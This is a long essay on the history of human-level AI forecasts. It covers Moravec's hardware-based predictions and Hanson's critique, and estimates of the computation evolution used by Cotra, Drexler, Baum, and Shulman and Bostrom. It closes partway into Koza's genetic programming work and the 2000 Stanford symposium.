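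Chess was the main public exception to the long freeze, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until one beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed this progress to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

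Faster computers also automated some of the programmers' work. The text-reading programs of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

### Hanson's questions

Hanson wrote in March 1998 that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he wanted to know whose computers determined how fast the field progressed. If progress depended on the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast one before 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, large computers made of thousands of small processors.

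Moravec answered that AI research had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others hadn't believed it needed one. During a 1992 sabbatical at the manufacturer of the Connection Machine, he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto 4,096 of the machine's processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation.

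Moravec calculated that pooling all the equipment at 1 per cent of AI sites would multiply their computing power by 100, an advantage of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would probably reduce funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that this would still be a gain on Moravec's own logic, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much for each. He asked whether Moravec therefore endorsed the plan.

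Moravec then qualified his claim. He wrote that if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight, other bottlenecks would become more important, but that "under current circumstances" computer power determined the pace of progress. A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, his figure for the brain, so he was conceding that brain-scale hardware wouldn't quickly produce human-level AI if it arrived suddenly. His forecast therefore depended on researchers improving their programs as their computers gradually got faster.

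Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought processing power was the limit there, and had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had. If they were right, the record of vision and chess programs gives little reason to expect faster computers to help with common sense.

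Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. Most of human intelligence is unconscious, he argued, and requires teraops of processing and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

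Hanson was right that the examples were a biased sample. Moravec could have replied better by citing an example from his own paper, a 1992 speech program called Sphinx II that learned to detect words by training on hundreds of hours of recordings. When a computer is fast enough to learn from data, processing power also makes knowledge easier to acquire, so the two kinds of field are less separate than Hanson assumed in his question.

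The neural-network researcher Wlodzislaw Duch raised a different counterexample in the same exchange. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large AI programme of the 1980s, had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but it achieved little. Duch said speed was necessary, but so was the proper structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, he argued, while AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. That is a good reason to think AI couldn't have succeeded earlier, but Duch had already agreed that speed was necessary.

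### Moravec's model of researchers and computers

On 28 March Moravec sent a simple model of his intuition. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 per year, as does a workstation with full support. The workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times more. A million is about 2^20, so a workstation for the same money reaches that level after 20 doublings, which Moravec put at year 20.

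He then supposed that the field fired some of its 1,000 researchers and spent the money on computers for the others:

| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with a workstation | Year it reaches 10^8 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

(Moravec simplified the budget. If the survivors also got the salaries of the people who left, their computers would be up to about twice as powerful as the table assumes and the dates as much as a year earlier.)

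In the last row, each researcher has a supercomputer costing $10 million per year, and the gain is only six years. Moravec thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in 14 years to find the right programs. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The labour differs much more than the dates do, since 1,000 people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, while ten people working for 14 years put in 140.

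Hanson called this "the start of a model". To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many steps of trial and error AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Economists would call this a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of people and computers. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

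This objection weakens the original argument because the model's date is the year in which the hardware is ready, on the assumption that 1,000 researchers will have finished the software by then. If the software took 40,000 person-years, the same 1,000 people would need until year 40, even though their computers had been fast enough since year 20. Faster computers would presumably make each researcher more productive, as Moravec's experience at Stanford suggests, but the model doesn't include this effect.

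The reader David Villa asked why someone shouldn't simply spend the money on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec thought the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off. He wrote that computing power grows only in proportion to the money spent but exponentially with time, so he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". In the 1970s he had himself called for a crash programme of this kind.

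### Hardware against software in chess

People were still arguing about the third premise in December 2021, in the comments on Yudkowsky's history of such forecasts. Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, argued that computing power deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort on AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, objected that steady effort keeps producing new algorithms, so software can improve even when the number of researchers grows slowly.

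Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used chess to measure how much hardware and software had each contributed to progress. A later chess program could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less spending on computing than the actual winner, and later hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times more than software. But he got the opposite result when he asked what it took to reach the standard of 2015, because the old programs couldn't play at that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

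Both results fit a suggestion by another commenter, Mark Xu, that each algorithm benefits greatly from more computing power only within a certain range, beyond which someone has to find a new algorithm. In that case, faster hardware produces steady progress only if researchers keep finding new algorithms in time. Hanson would also expect hardware to matter more in chess than in any other field.

### Where the software would come from

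Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom each had a plan for getting the software, but disagreed about how much anyone would need to understand first. Moravec's plan required the least understanding. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He arrived at the ten-year spacing by matching the animals' brains to the steady growth of computer power.

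In his essay on Edge, Moravec noted that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, and that technology was growing more complex ten million times as fast, or doubling every 18 months. He expected companies to compete to sell better robots, and trial and error to be enough where engineers lacked insight. He found the comparison with evolution reassuring because it showed that a path of small, useful steps exists. But in his schedule he assumed that robot makers would have mouse-level software within about a decade of getting mouse-level computers, which is the third premise again.

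In his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil proposed that researchers work out what each of the brain's several hundred regions does and build machines that use the same methods. He rejected the approach of CYC, a project whose staff had spent years typing common-sense facts into a database. He also rejected running one huge evolutionary algorithm, agreeing with Lanier that it would get stuck on a mediocre solution.

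Moravec expected other approaches to reach human-level AI before detailed simulations of nervous systems did. He cited a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems, that it is usually easier to design a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to explain how an existing circuit does it. Kurzweil hoped to save computation by replacing clusters of neurons with equivalent algorithms, but someone would first have to find out what each cluster does, which is the harder of Braitenberg's two tasks. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a 2011 critique of Kurzweil by Allen rested mostly on disagreement about how fast brain science and AI were advancing.

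In 1998, Bostrom proposed copying much less of the brain. He wanted to build an artificial neural network with roughly the right starting structure, give it the brain's learning rules, connect it to cameras and microphones, and let it learn as a child does. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

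Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks by adjusting their connections to reduce errors, would suffice, because it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. AI developers have since used it to train vastly larger networks, before neuroscientists have discovered the brain's own learning rules. His plan still came closest to what they did, because it left most of the content to learning.

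Jerry Ravetz, another of Bostrom's critics, thought the malfunctions of ordinary computer systems should dispel such hopes. As Bostrom understood the objection, software grows so bulky and full of bugs that faster computers bring no benefit. He replied that the brain works reliably despite its unreliable parts, and that software modelled on it might tolerate errors in the same way. But he agreed that software seemed to be a harder problem than hardware.

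### What Moravec forecast in 1988

Later writers disagree about the date Moravec forecast in his first book, *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts", and *Timeline of AI timelines* also records the forecast as 2010. Christiano thought this was probably a misreading. Moravec estimated at the time that a humanlike machine would need 10^13 operations per second, and Christiano quoted a sentence from the book saying that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030.

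Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasts, skimmed Moravec's *Mind Children* and found a prediction of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within 40 years, or by 2028. Moravec also seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. His own summary supports the later dates. In his 1998 preface, he wrote that the book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in 40 years.

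So 2010 was Moravec's date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. It would also be his date for AI only if he expected someone to use the supercomputer for that purpose, and he recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s such use had seemed unlikely. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available.

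### Which forecasts came true

The hardware forecasts did well from about 1980 onwards, except for Kurzweil's:

| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: a million PDP-10s' worth of computing (about 10^12 operations per second) for $1 million | 1986 | Supercomputers did only about 10^9 in 1990 |
| Moravec, late 1970s: the same power in a supercomputer | About 20 years later | The fastest did 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997 |
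| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | Chips reached about this price by 2020 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14 in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L did 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | Before 2030 | One high-end gaming graphics card did about this in 2023 |
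| Kurzweil: brain-scale hardware for $1,000 | By 2020 | At least ten times too optimistic |

The graphics card is a match only for speed. Moravec also wanted 10^14 bytes of memory, and such cards have thousands of times less.

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power as computers got faster. He recounts putting it at 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The fastest supercomputer had passed his first estimate before he published his last, though he could reply that AI researchers weren't using that machine.

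The forecasters also allowed for a delay between hardware and AI. Kurzweil expected the software around 2030, ten years after the hardware, and a singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. In his 1998 preface, Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach humanlike competence in 40 years, or about 2038, roughly a decade after his paper's date for the hardware. Bostrom noted in October 2005 that supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, and explained that he had only meant to outline the case for expecting it by then.

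Moravec's own robots are a fairer test of the third premise than supercomputers that AI researchers couldn't use, because the robots' researchers had the hardware. He considered 1,000 MIPS adequate for a rough three-dimensional sense of space, and research computers reached that speed by 2000. In May 1998 he planned to have factory vehicles working in unmapped areas by about 2000, mass-market machines such as small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, and multipurpose robots by 2010. In April 2004 he wrote that Seegrid, which he had co-founded, was still building its self-navigating vehicles, with about as much computing power as a guppy's brain.

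## Estimates of the computation evolution used

Moravec's figure for the brain measures what one finished mind does in a second. Anyone who took evolution as the guide needed a different number, the total work of all the nervous systems that natural selection tried out before it produced a human one. The usual estimate multiplies three quantities:

total operations = animals alive at one time × operations per second in each × seconds since neurons appeared

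The formula treats each animal's life as a test of the design it was born with. Repeating all those tests on a computer would require simulating every animal's nervous system, and the formula gives how much computation that would take. It does not establish whether anyone would need to repeat them.

### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020 as one of six ways of guessing how much computation training a very powerful AI system would take.

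Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16. For the animals, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny roundworm, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. The rest is multiplication:

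10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Fugaku, the $1 billion supercomputer that Carlsmith mentioned, would need about eight quadrillion years to do that much work.

An estimate of the computation it took to produce human intelligence can be based on worms because tiny animals were so numerous that they did most of the computing for nearly all of the period. In Cotra's comparison, seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the worms' total, but there have been billions of people only very recently. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the population before farming at fewer than 10 million, and 10 million people would perform only about a thousandth as many operations as the worms.

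### How much each factor matters

The date chosen for the first neurons has little effect on the total, because even a billion years is only about 3 × 10^16 seconds. The population size matters more. Cotra cited estimates of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, which would raise or lower the total by a factor of ten.

The number of operations per animal is the hardest to defend. Divided among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, 10^4 FLOP/s allows about 33 for each one. Cotra's figure for a person allows about 10,000 per neuron. Worm neurons have far fewer connections than human ones, which may justify some of the difference, but Shulman and Bostrom reported that even extremely simple neuron models use about 1,000 FLOP/s, and that a realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour uses 1,200,000. Putting those figures into Cotra's formula raises the total a lot:

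| Change to Cotra's figures | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| A billion years | 3 × 10^41 |
| 10^20 or 10^22 worms | 10^40 or 10^42 |
| 1,000 FLOP/s for each of 302 neurons | 3 × 10^42 |
| 1,200,000 FLOP/s for each of 302 neurons | 4 × 10^45 |

The old disagreement about how much computing a neuron does also affects the estimate of the computation evolution used, and by much more than any doubt about the fossil record does.

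*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes how the forecaster Ege Erdil tried to estimate evolution's computation without counting animals. Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. After allowing for sunlight that never reaches living things and for real systems using far more than the minimum energy, Erdil arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

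Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was still far too high, because few living things process information as efficiently as a human brain. They got 6 × 10^40 using the rate at which a brain turns energy into computation, and 2 × 10^40 using the rate for a whole human body. They proposed these as upper limits, although both are slightly below Cotra's estimate. They also pointed out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did, in which case a limit on what evolution could have computed doesn't limit what it would take to simulate evolution.

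### Drexler's 10^38

The idea is at least 25 years older than Cotra's report. On 8 October 1997, Finney asked the Extropians list about a claim that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had a plan for producing intelligence by simulating evolution. Finney remembered the plan as a simulation of the primordial Earth in which life would arise and become intelligent.

Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, answered by reposting a message from December 1995. In that message, Drexler's plan was less ambitious. It started with very simple creatures in a simulated world, where they had to solve problems to get food and those that did better left more descendants. Drexler had calculated that simulating every brain that existed from the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, until humanity appeared would take 10^38 machine instructions.

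The evidence for this figure is thin. Clark got it from Carl Feynman, told readers it was third hand, and described Drexler's calculations as "informal and unpublished". The figure seems to survive only in reports like Clark's. Spread evenly over 570 million years, 10^38 instructions come to about 6 × 10^21 per second, or 60 million human brains at Moravec's rate. Without Drexler's working, nobody can tell why his figure is a thousand times lower than Cotra's, though he may have left out the worms or assumed less computation per animal.

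Drexler also drew the opposite conclusion from such numbers to the one later writers drew. He expected computers built from molecular parts, and according to Clark, one the size of a large factory could perform all 10^38 instructions in about two years. On this view, a fast enough machine could produce AI without anyone understanding intelligence, and superhuman AI could follow a couple of years after the first nanocomputers. The calculation therefore made AI look near only to people who expected such hardware soon. The factory-sized machine would have to perform about 1.6 × 10^30 instructions per second, some four trillion times Fugaku's speed, and nobody has built anything close to it.

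The total also depends on how far back the count begins. In July 1998 a list member called Hara Ra asked how many machine cycles it took to get from archaeobacteria, an ancient kind of microbe, to human beings, and doubted that it was less than 10^50. Clark (1998), in *The Singularity*, replied with Drexler's 10^38. Drexler counted only brains, which microbes lack, so the two numbers don't conflict. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes alive today. If that many had lived at every moment for 3.5 billion years, Hara Ra's guess would work out to about 200 operations per second for each microbe.

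Shulman and Bostrom started with nervous systems because computers run on electricity, so an AI builder doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They noted one dissenter, the computer scientist Eric Baum, who thought that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, in how the genome is organised.

### Counting creatures instead of operations

In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) argued that evolution, rather than the brain, did most of the computation that produced the mind. When he announced the book on a successor to the Extropians list in January 2004, he said this made AGI much more challenging than most authors thought.

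In the book's fifth chapter, Baum made a very rough estimate that evolution had run through 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings. If evolution had searched for the right genetic program by trying every possible string of 0s and 1s, 10^35 attempts would have been enough only for strings of about 116 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings. Baum estimated the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, so evolution can't have found it by blindly trying every possibility.

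Baum then imagined a better search method that finds the best n-bit program after looking at only n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31, which he rounded up to 10^32. Evolution may have involved that many attempts, so this kind of search would have had a chance of working.

This argument required the number of creatures only to within a few orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom give Baum's estimate as a range, from 10^30 to 10^40. But each creature counts as one attempt, and testing it may take many operations. A worm that performs 10^4 operations per second and lives for two weeks performs about 10^10 in total. A person who performs 10^15 per second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. Baum's 10^35 is a number of creatures and Cotra's 10^41 is a number of operations, so the two can't be compared directly.

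Cotra's population can be converted into a total number of creatures and compared with Baum's estimate. If 10^21 worms are alive at once and each lives for about 10^6 seconds, then 10^31 worms live over 10^16 seconds. That is 10,000 times fewer than Baum's central figure of 10^35, but still within his range. Baum's 10^35 creatures, if worm-like, would perform about 10^45 operations in total.

In *Eric Baum*, the physicist Steve Hsu (2009) drew a pessimistic lesson from Baum's book. He repeated a remark from 2008 that most naive analyses estimate what it takes to simulate a brain but not what it takes to evolve one. In his view, even a very crude estimate of the computing power nature had used made the outlook for AI poor, however far one extrapolated Moore's law. He thought the best hope was to "cheat" by copying the human brain as closely as possible.

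Yudkowsky recalls an unnamed person making a similar argument online around 2006. This person added up the computation done by every brain before modern humans, got 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI wasn't coming soon. Yudkowsky says in a note that he has forgotten the exact figure, which was "10^40-something". His account is decent evidence that people were making the argument, but he wrote it 15 years later in a partly invented dialogue, so it is poor evidence for any particular number.

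### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because a programmer would have to simulate them to find out how well each design performed. They multiplied an estimated 10^19 living insects by 10^5 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, to get 10^24 insect neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and everything else, for a total of 10^25.

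They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to run a billion years of evolution in a single year. The speed is:

10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

Simulating a neuron could take anywhere from about 1 FLOP/s, for a program that treats whole groups of neurons as units, to about 10^10 FLOP/s, for a very detailed model of each cell. Shulman and Bostrom gave the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Multiplying their factors gives the top of this range, but at 1 FLOP/s per neuron the product is 10^34, not 10^31.

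Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total, so comparing it with these speeds requires multiplying them by the computer's running time of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The corrected range then becomes 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is about a third of the lowest total only because Cotra counted 10^16 seconds instead of the roughly 3 × 10^16 in a billion years. The worms' 10^25 FLOP/s is equal to 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each.

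When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP/s. They reported that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and concluded that even a century of further progress wouldn't close the gap. At that pace, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude and brings the fastest machine to 10^31, the bottom of the range as they printed it. The corrected figure would take about 120 years to reach, which better supports their conclusion, and the top of the range would take nearly 190. They thought that buying more machines or running them for longer could make up only a few orders of magnitude.

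| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, by 1995 | Every brain from the Cambrian until humanity | 10^38 |
| Baum, 2004 | 10^35 creatures | About 10^45 if all were worms |
| Unnamed person, about 2006 | Every brain before modern humans | "10^40-something" |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2012 | 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^21 worm-like animals for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

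### Simulating the world as well as the brains

All these totals count only nervous systems. Finney raised this problem as soon as Clark had reposted the message about Drexler. Finney wrote that brains become intelligent because their surroundings challenge them. Frogs need tongues and flies before they can evolve brains that predict how a fly will move, and apes need hands and branches. A brute-force simulation would therefore have to include bodies and a good part of the living world. Brains make up so little of the biosphere by volume that Finney expected these additions to raise the total by four or five orders of magnitude, which would bring Drexler's figure to 10^42 or 10^43.

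Clark agreed that simulating brains alone wouldn't be enough but rejected the argument from volume. Clark argued that a computer that could simulate brains, the most complex objects known, could surely simulate trees and rivers. The simulation also wouldn't have to reproduce the Earth as it was on any particular day. Clark gave the example of a weather model, which can't predict the weather a month ahead but can produce a month of weather that a meteorologist couldn't tell from the real thing. That would be realistic enough for creatures to evolve in.

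Bostrom agreed with Clark about how much computation would be needed, but saw a drawback in reducing it by simplifying the simulated environment. Drexler's argument was attractive because it seemed to set a definite upper limit, since repeating everything evolution did would have to produce intelligence. Bostrom doubted even this, because nobody knows how lucky evolution was on Earth. A simulation with a simplified environment no longer repeats everything evolution did, so the computation it uses is not a certain upper limit.

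Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, raised Finney's objection again in 2022, this time against Cotra's estimate. Cotra had expected simulating the environment to take less computation than simulating the brains, or at least not much more, and had noted that AI systems for playing video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves. Sempere wasn't convinced that this would hold for an environment rich enough for intelligence to evolve, and suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as points of comparison.

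Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation simulating the environment would add. A computer that can run Minecraft performs at most about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Running a computer used to simulate the global atmosphere for the same time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

This comparison understates the objection because it allows only one computer's worth of surroundings for 10^21 animals. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as the brains. Sharing environments would reduce this. Using as much computation for the environment as for the brains would only double Cotra's total, and would provide one Minecraft-capable computer for every plot five metres square on the Earth's surface. That seems like enough for a few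 large animals, but by Cotra's count each plot would also contain 50 million worms. So the objection is serious only if small animals need detailed surroundings of their own.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle this by finding the simplest world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they realised that estimating the computation for such a world would mean relying on their own guess about what might be enough. The estimate would therefore lack the appeal of the evolution figure, which is based on something that happened. Bostrom had made much the same point about Drexler's plan in 1997.

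*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger called Meandering Moose, takes the opposite approach and simplifies nothing. Meandering Moose argued that there is no good reason to single out neurons, because DNA is what changes from one generation to the next, and an animal's thoughts affect its descendants' DNA only by helping it survive and reproduce, just as its heart and digestion do. The estimate therefore counts atoms. It multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, by a million to cover other life and the surroundings, and by 10^16 seconds, at one operation per atom per second. The post gives the answer as 10^70, but these factors multiply to 10^60.

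One operation per second is surely too few for an atom, as Meandering Moose conceded, and a total based on today's human population is arbitrary. The argument about neurons is stronger than the arithmetic, and shows that 10^41 can't be all the computation evolution did, although it could still be a reasonable estimate for the part a programmer would want to copy. Shulman and Bostrom thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one that imitates nature most closely. A programmer could set abstract problems instead, and might measure a creature's ability with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime.

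### Brains that did little to produce ours

The formula may also include far too much computation. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, insects had about a million times as many neurons as all the humans alive before farming. Ten million people performing 10^15 FLOP/s each for 300,000 years comes to about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total of 10^41. Almost all of that total comes from animals with very few neurons.

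Most of those animals weren't our ancestors. The line that led to today's nematodes separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so mammals couldn't inherit any later improvements to worm brains. Counting the failed lines would be reasonable if evolution had been selecting for intelligence in every line, since nobody could know in advance which would succeed, but the worms were under little pressure to become more intelligent.

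Shulman and Bostrom make this point more broadly. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and the disadvantages of greater intelligence often outweigh its benefits. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal.

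The insect total is probably too high. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect had a fruit fly's brain, though they thought most of the smaller species might have only a few thousand neurons. At 3,000 neurons each, the total falls by a factor of about 30. A programmer who selected only for intelligence might reduce the computation far more. Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating this reduction and wrote that, for all they knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 operations, still far more than Fugaku could perform, while reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16, which by Moravec's estimate one human brain performs in less than two minutes.

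## Whether engineers would have to repeat evolution's search

Engineers would need as much computation as evolution used only if they had to search as evolution did, by trying blind changes and keeping the ones that work. In 1950, Alan Turing compared evolution to the search for a good "child-machine", a simple program that people could teach. The machine's structure corresponded to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. But he expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because someone who can see why a machine fails can often think of a change that would help.

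In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) traces his method, genetic programming, to that passage. The method kept the random changes, though, so his records of the computing it used are some of the best evidence from the period on how much computing a blind search needs.

### The Stanford symposium

Koza presented his figures at Stanford on 1 April 2000, at a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it. According to an attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), 700 to 800 people came, more than the auditorium could hold. Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers argued about how and how soon machines would become intelligent.

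They also spent much of the afternoon debating whether the world should give up its most dangerous technologies, as Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle thought that would only leave them to worse people.

Kurzweil and Moravec expected fast progress in AI, while Holland and Koza expected slow progress. Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all human brains combined. Moravec described four generations of robots. The second would adjust its actions in response to internal signals of good and bad results, and the third would rehearse actions in a simulation of its surroundings before trying them. Each robot would do part of the search during its working life, so engineers wouldn't have to build a new robot to test every improvement.

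Holland was sceptical, though he had more reason than most to believe in artificial evolution, since his 1975 book had put genetic algorithms on a mathematical footing. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Holland was convinced that software was nowhere near doubling in effectiveness every 18 months. Linksvayer heard him compare AI with fusion power. Researchers had spent five decades and billions of dollars on fusion, and in Holland's view they hadn't got far because their theory wasn't good enough.

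Kurzweil had claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software too. When Holland asked him about it, he mentioned only better tools for programmers. Linksvayer, who had been eager to hear the reasoning, was disappointed. Neither Kurzweil nor Holland seems to have offered a measurement, so the exchange shows little except that Kurzweil had weak support for the claim at the time.

Holland also said that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go. This directly challenged Moravec, who hoped for multipurpose robots with roughly a lizard's abilities perhaps as soon as 2010. Later events favour Holland, since a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when nobody yet sold a robot that could do general housework.

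### How genetic programming works

Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, introduce genetic programming for beginners. It works like this:

1. The user chooses the parts that a program may contain and writes a fitness measure, which is a test that gives every candidate a score.
2. The computer assembles a large population of programs at random from those parts.
3. It runs every program and scores the result.
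4. It chooses programs to breed from, favouring those with high scores. It copies some unchanged, makes random changes to others (mutation) and swaps pieces between pairs (crossover).
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new generation until a program scores well enough or the user stops the run.

The "program" can be a set of instructions for building something else, such as an electrical circuit. Koza used one run to design a filter, a circuit that lets some frequencies through and blocks others. The best circuit in the first, random generation had only one useful part, a capacitor. By the end, the best circuit combined capacitors with inductors, met the specification and infringed a patent George Campbell had obtained in 1917.

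Koza explains why the first generation is always so poor. A filter with two capacitors and two inductors works only if all four are in the right places and have compatible values. The chance of getting this right at random shrinks quickly as the number of parts grows. Selection helps because a circuit with one useful part scores a little better than one with none, so the computer can keep it and add to it.

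Almost all the computing goes into step 3. The cost of a run is therefore roughly:

total operations = programs tested × operations per test

*Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop*, by Bennett, Koza and colleagues, gives an example using a system of ten processors, each with room for 32,000 programs. If testing a program takes a tenth of a second, a generation takes 3,200 seconds and 100 generations take almost four days. That is 32 million tests of about 53 million processor cycles each, or 1.7 × 10^15 cycles in total.

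Anyone who wanted to evolve a mind this way would have trouble with step 1. A simulator can measure how well a filter works in a fraction of a second, but nobody knew how to write a comparable test for intelligence. A test of adult conversation would be useless, because every program in the first thousand generations would score zero, leaving no basis for selecting among them. The test has to reward small early improvements, equivalent to adding one useful capacitor to a filter, and writing it requires knowing what the early stages of a mind look like. Holland's complaint about missing theory is most serious here. Koza's list of problems that suit his method includes those where nobody knows how to program a solution "but where the objective is clear", and those with good simulators for measuring candidates.

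Survival gave natural selection a test that nobody had to design, though a poor one for intelligence.

### Koza's brain-second

The attendee who reported for Ceptual Institute thought Koza the most unappreciated thinker at the symposium. People also came away with different ideas of what he had argued. Linksvayer thought that each of Koza's tasks was equivalent to about a second of brain activity, and that its cost was meant as a huge barrier to machine intelligence. In Kaplan's notes the brain-second is simply a unit of computing. Koza took the brain to have about 10^12 connections, each able to process information in about a millisecond:

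10^12 connections × 1,000 operations per second = 10^15 operations per second

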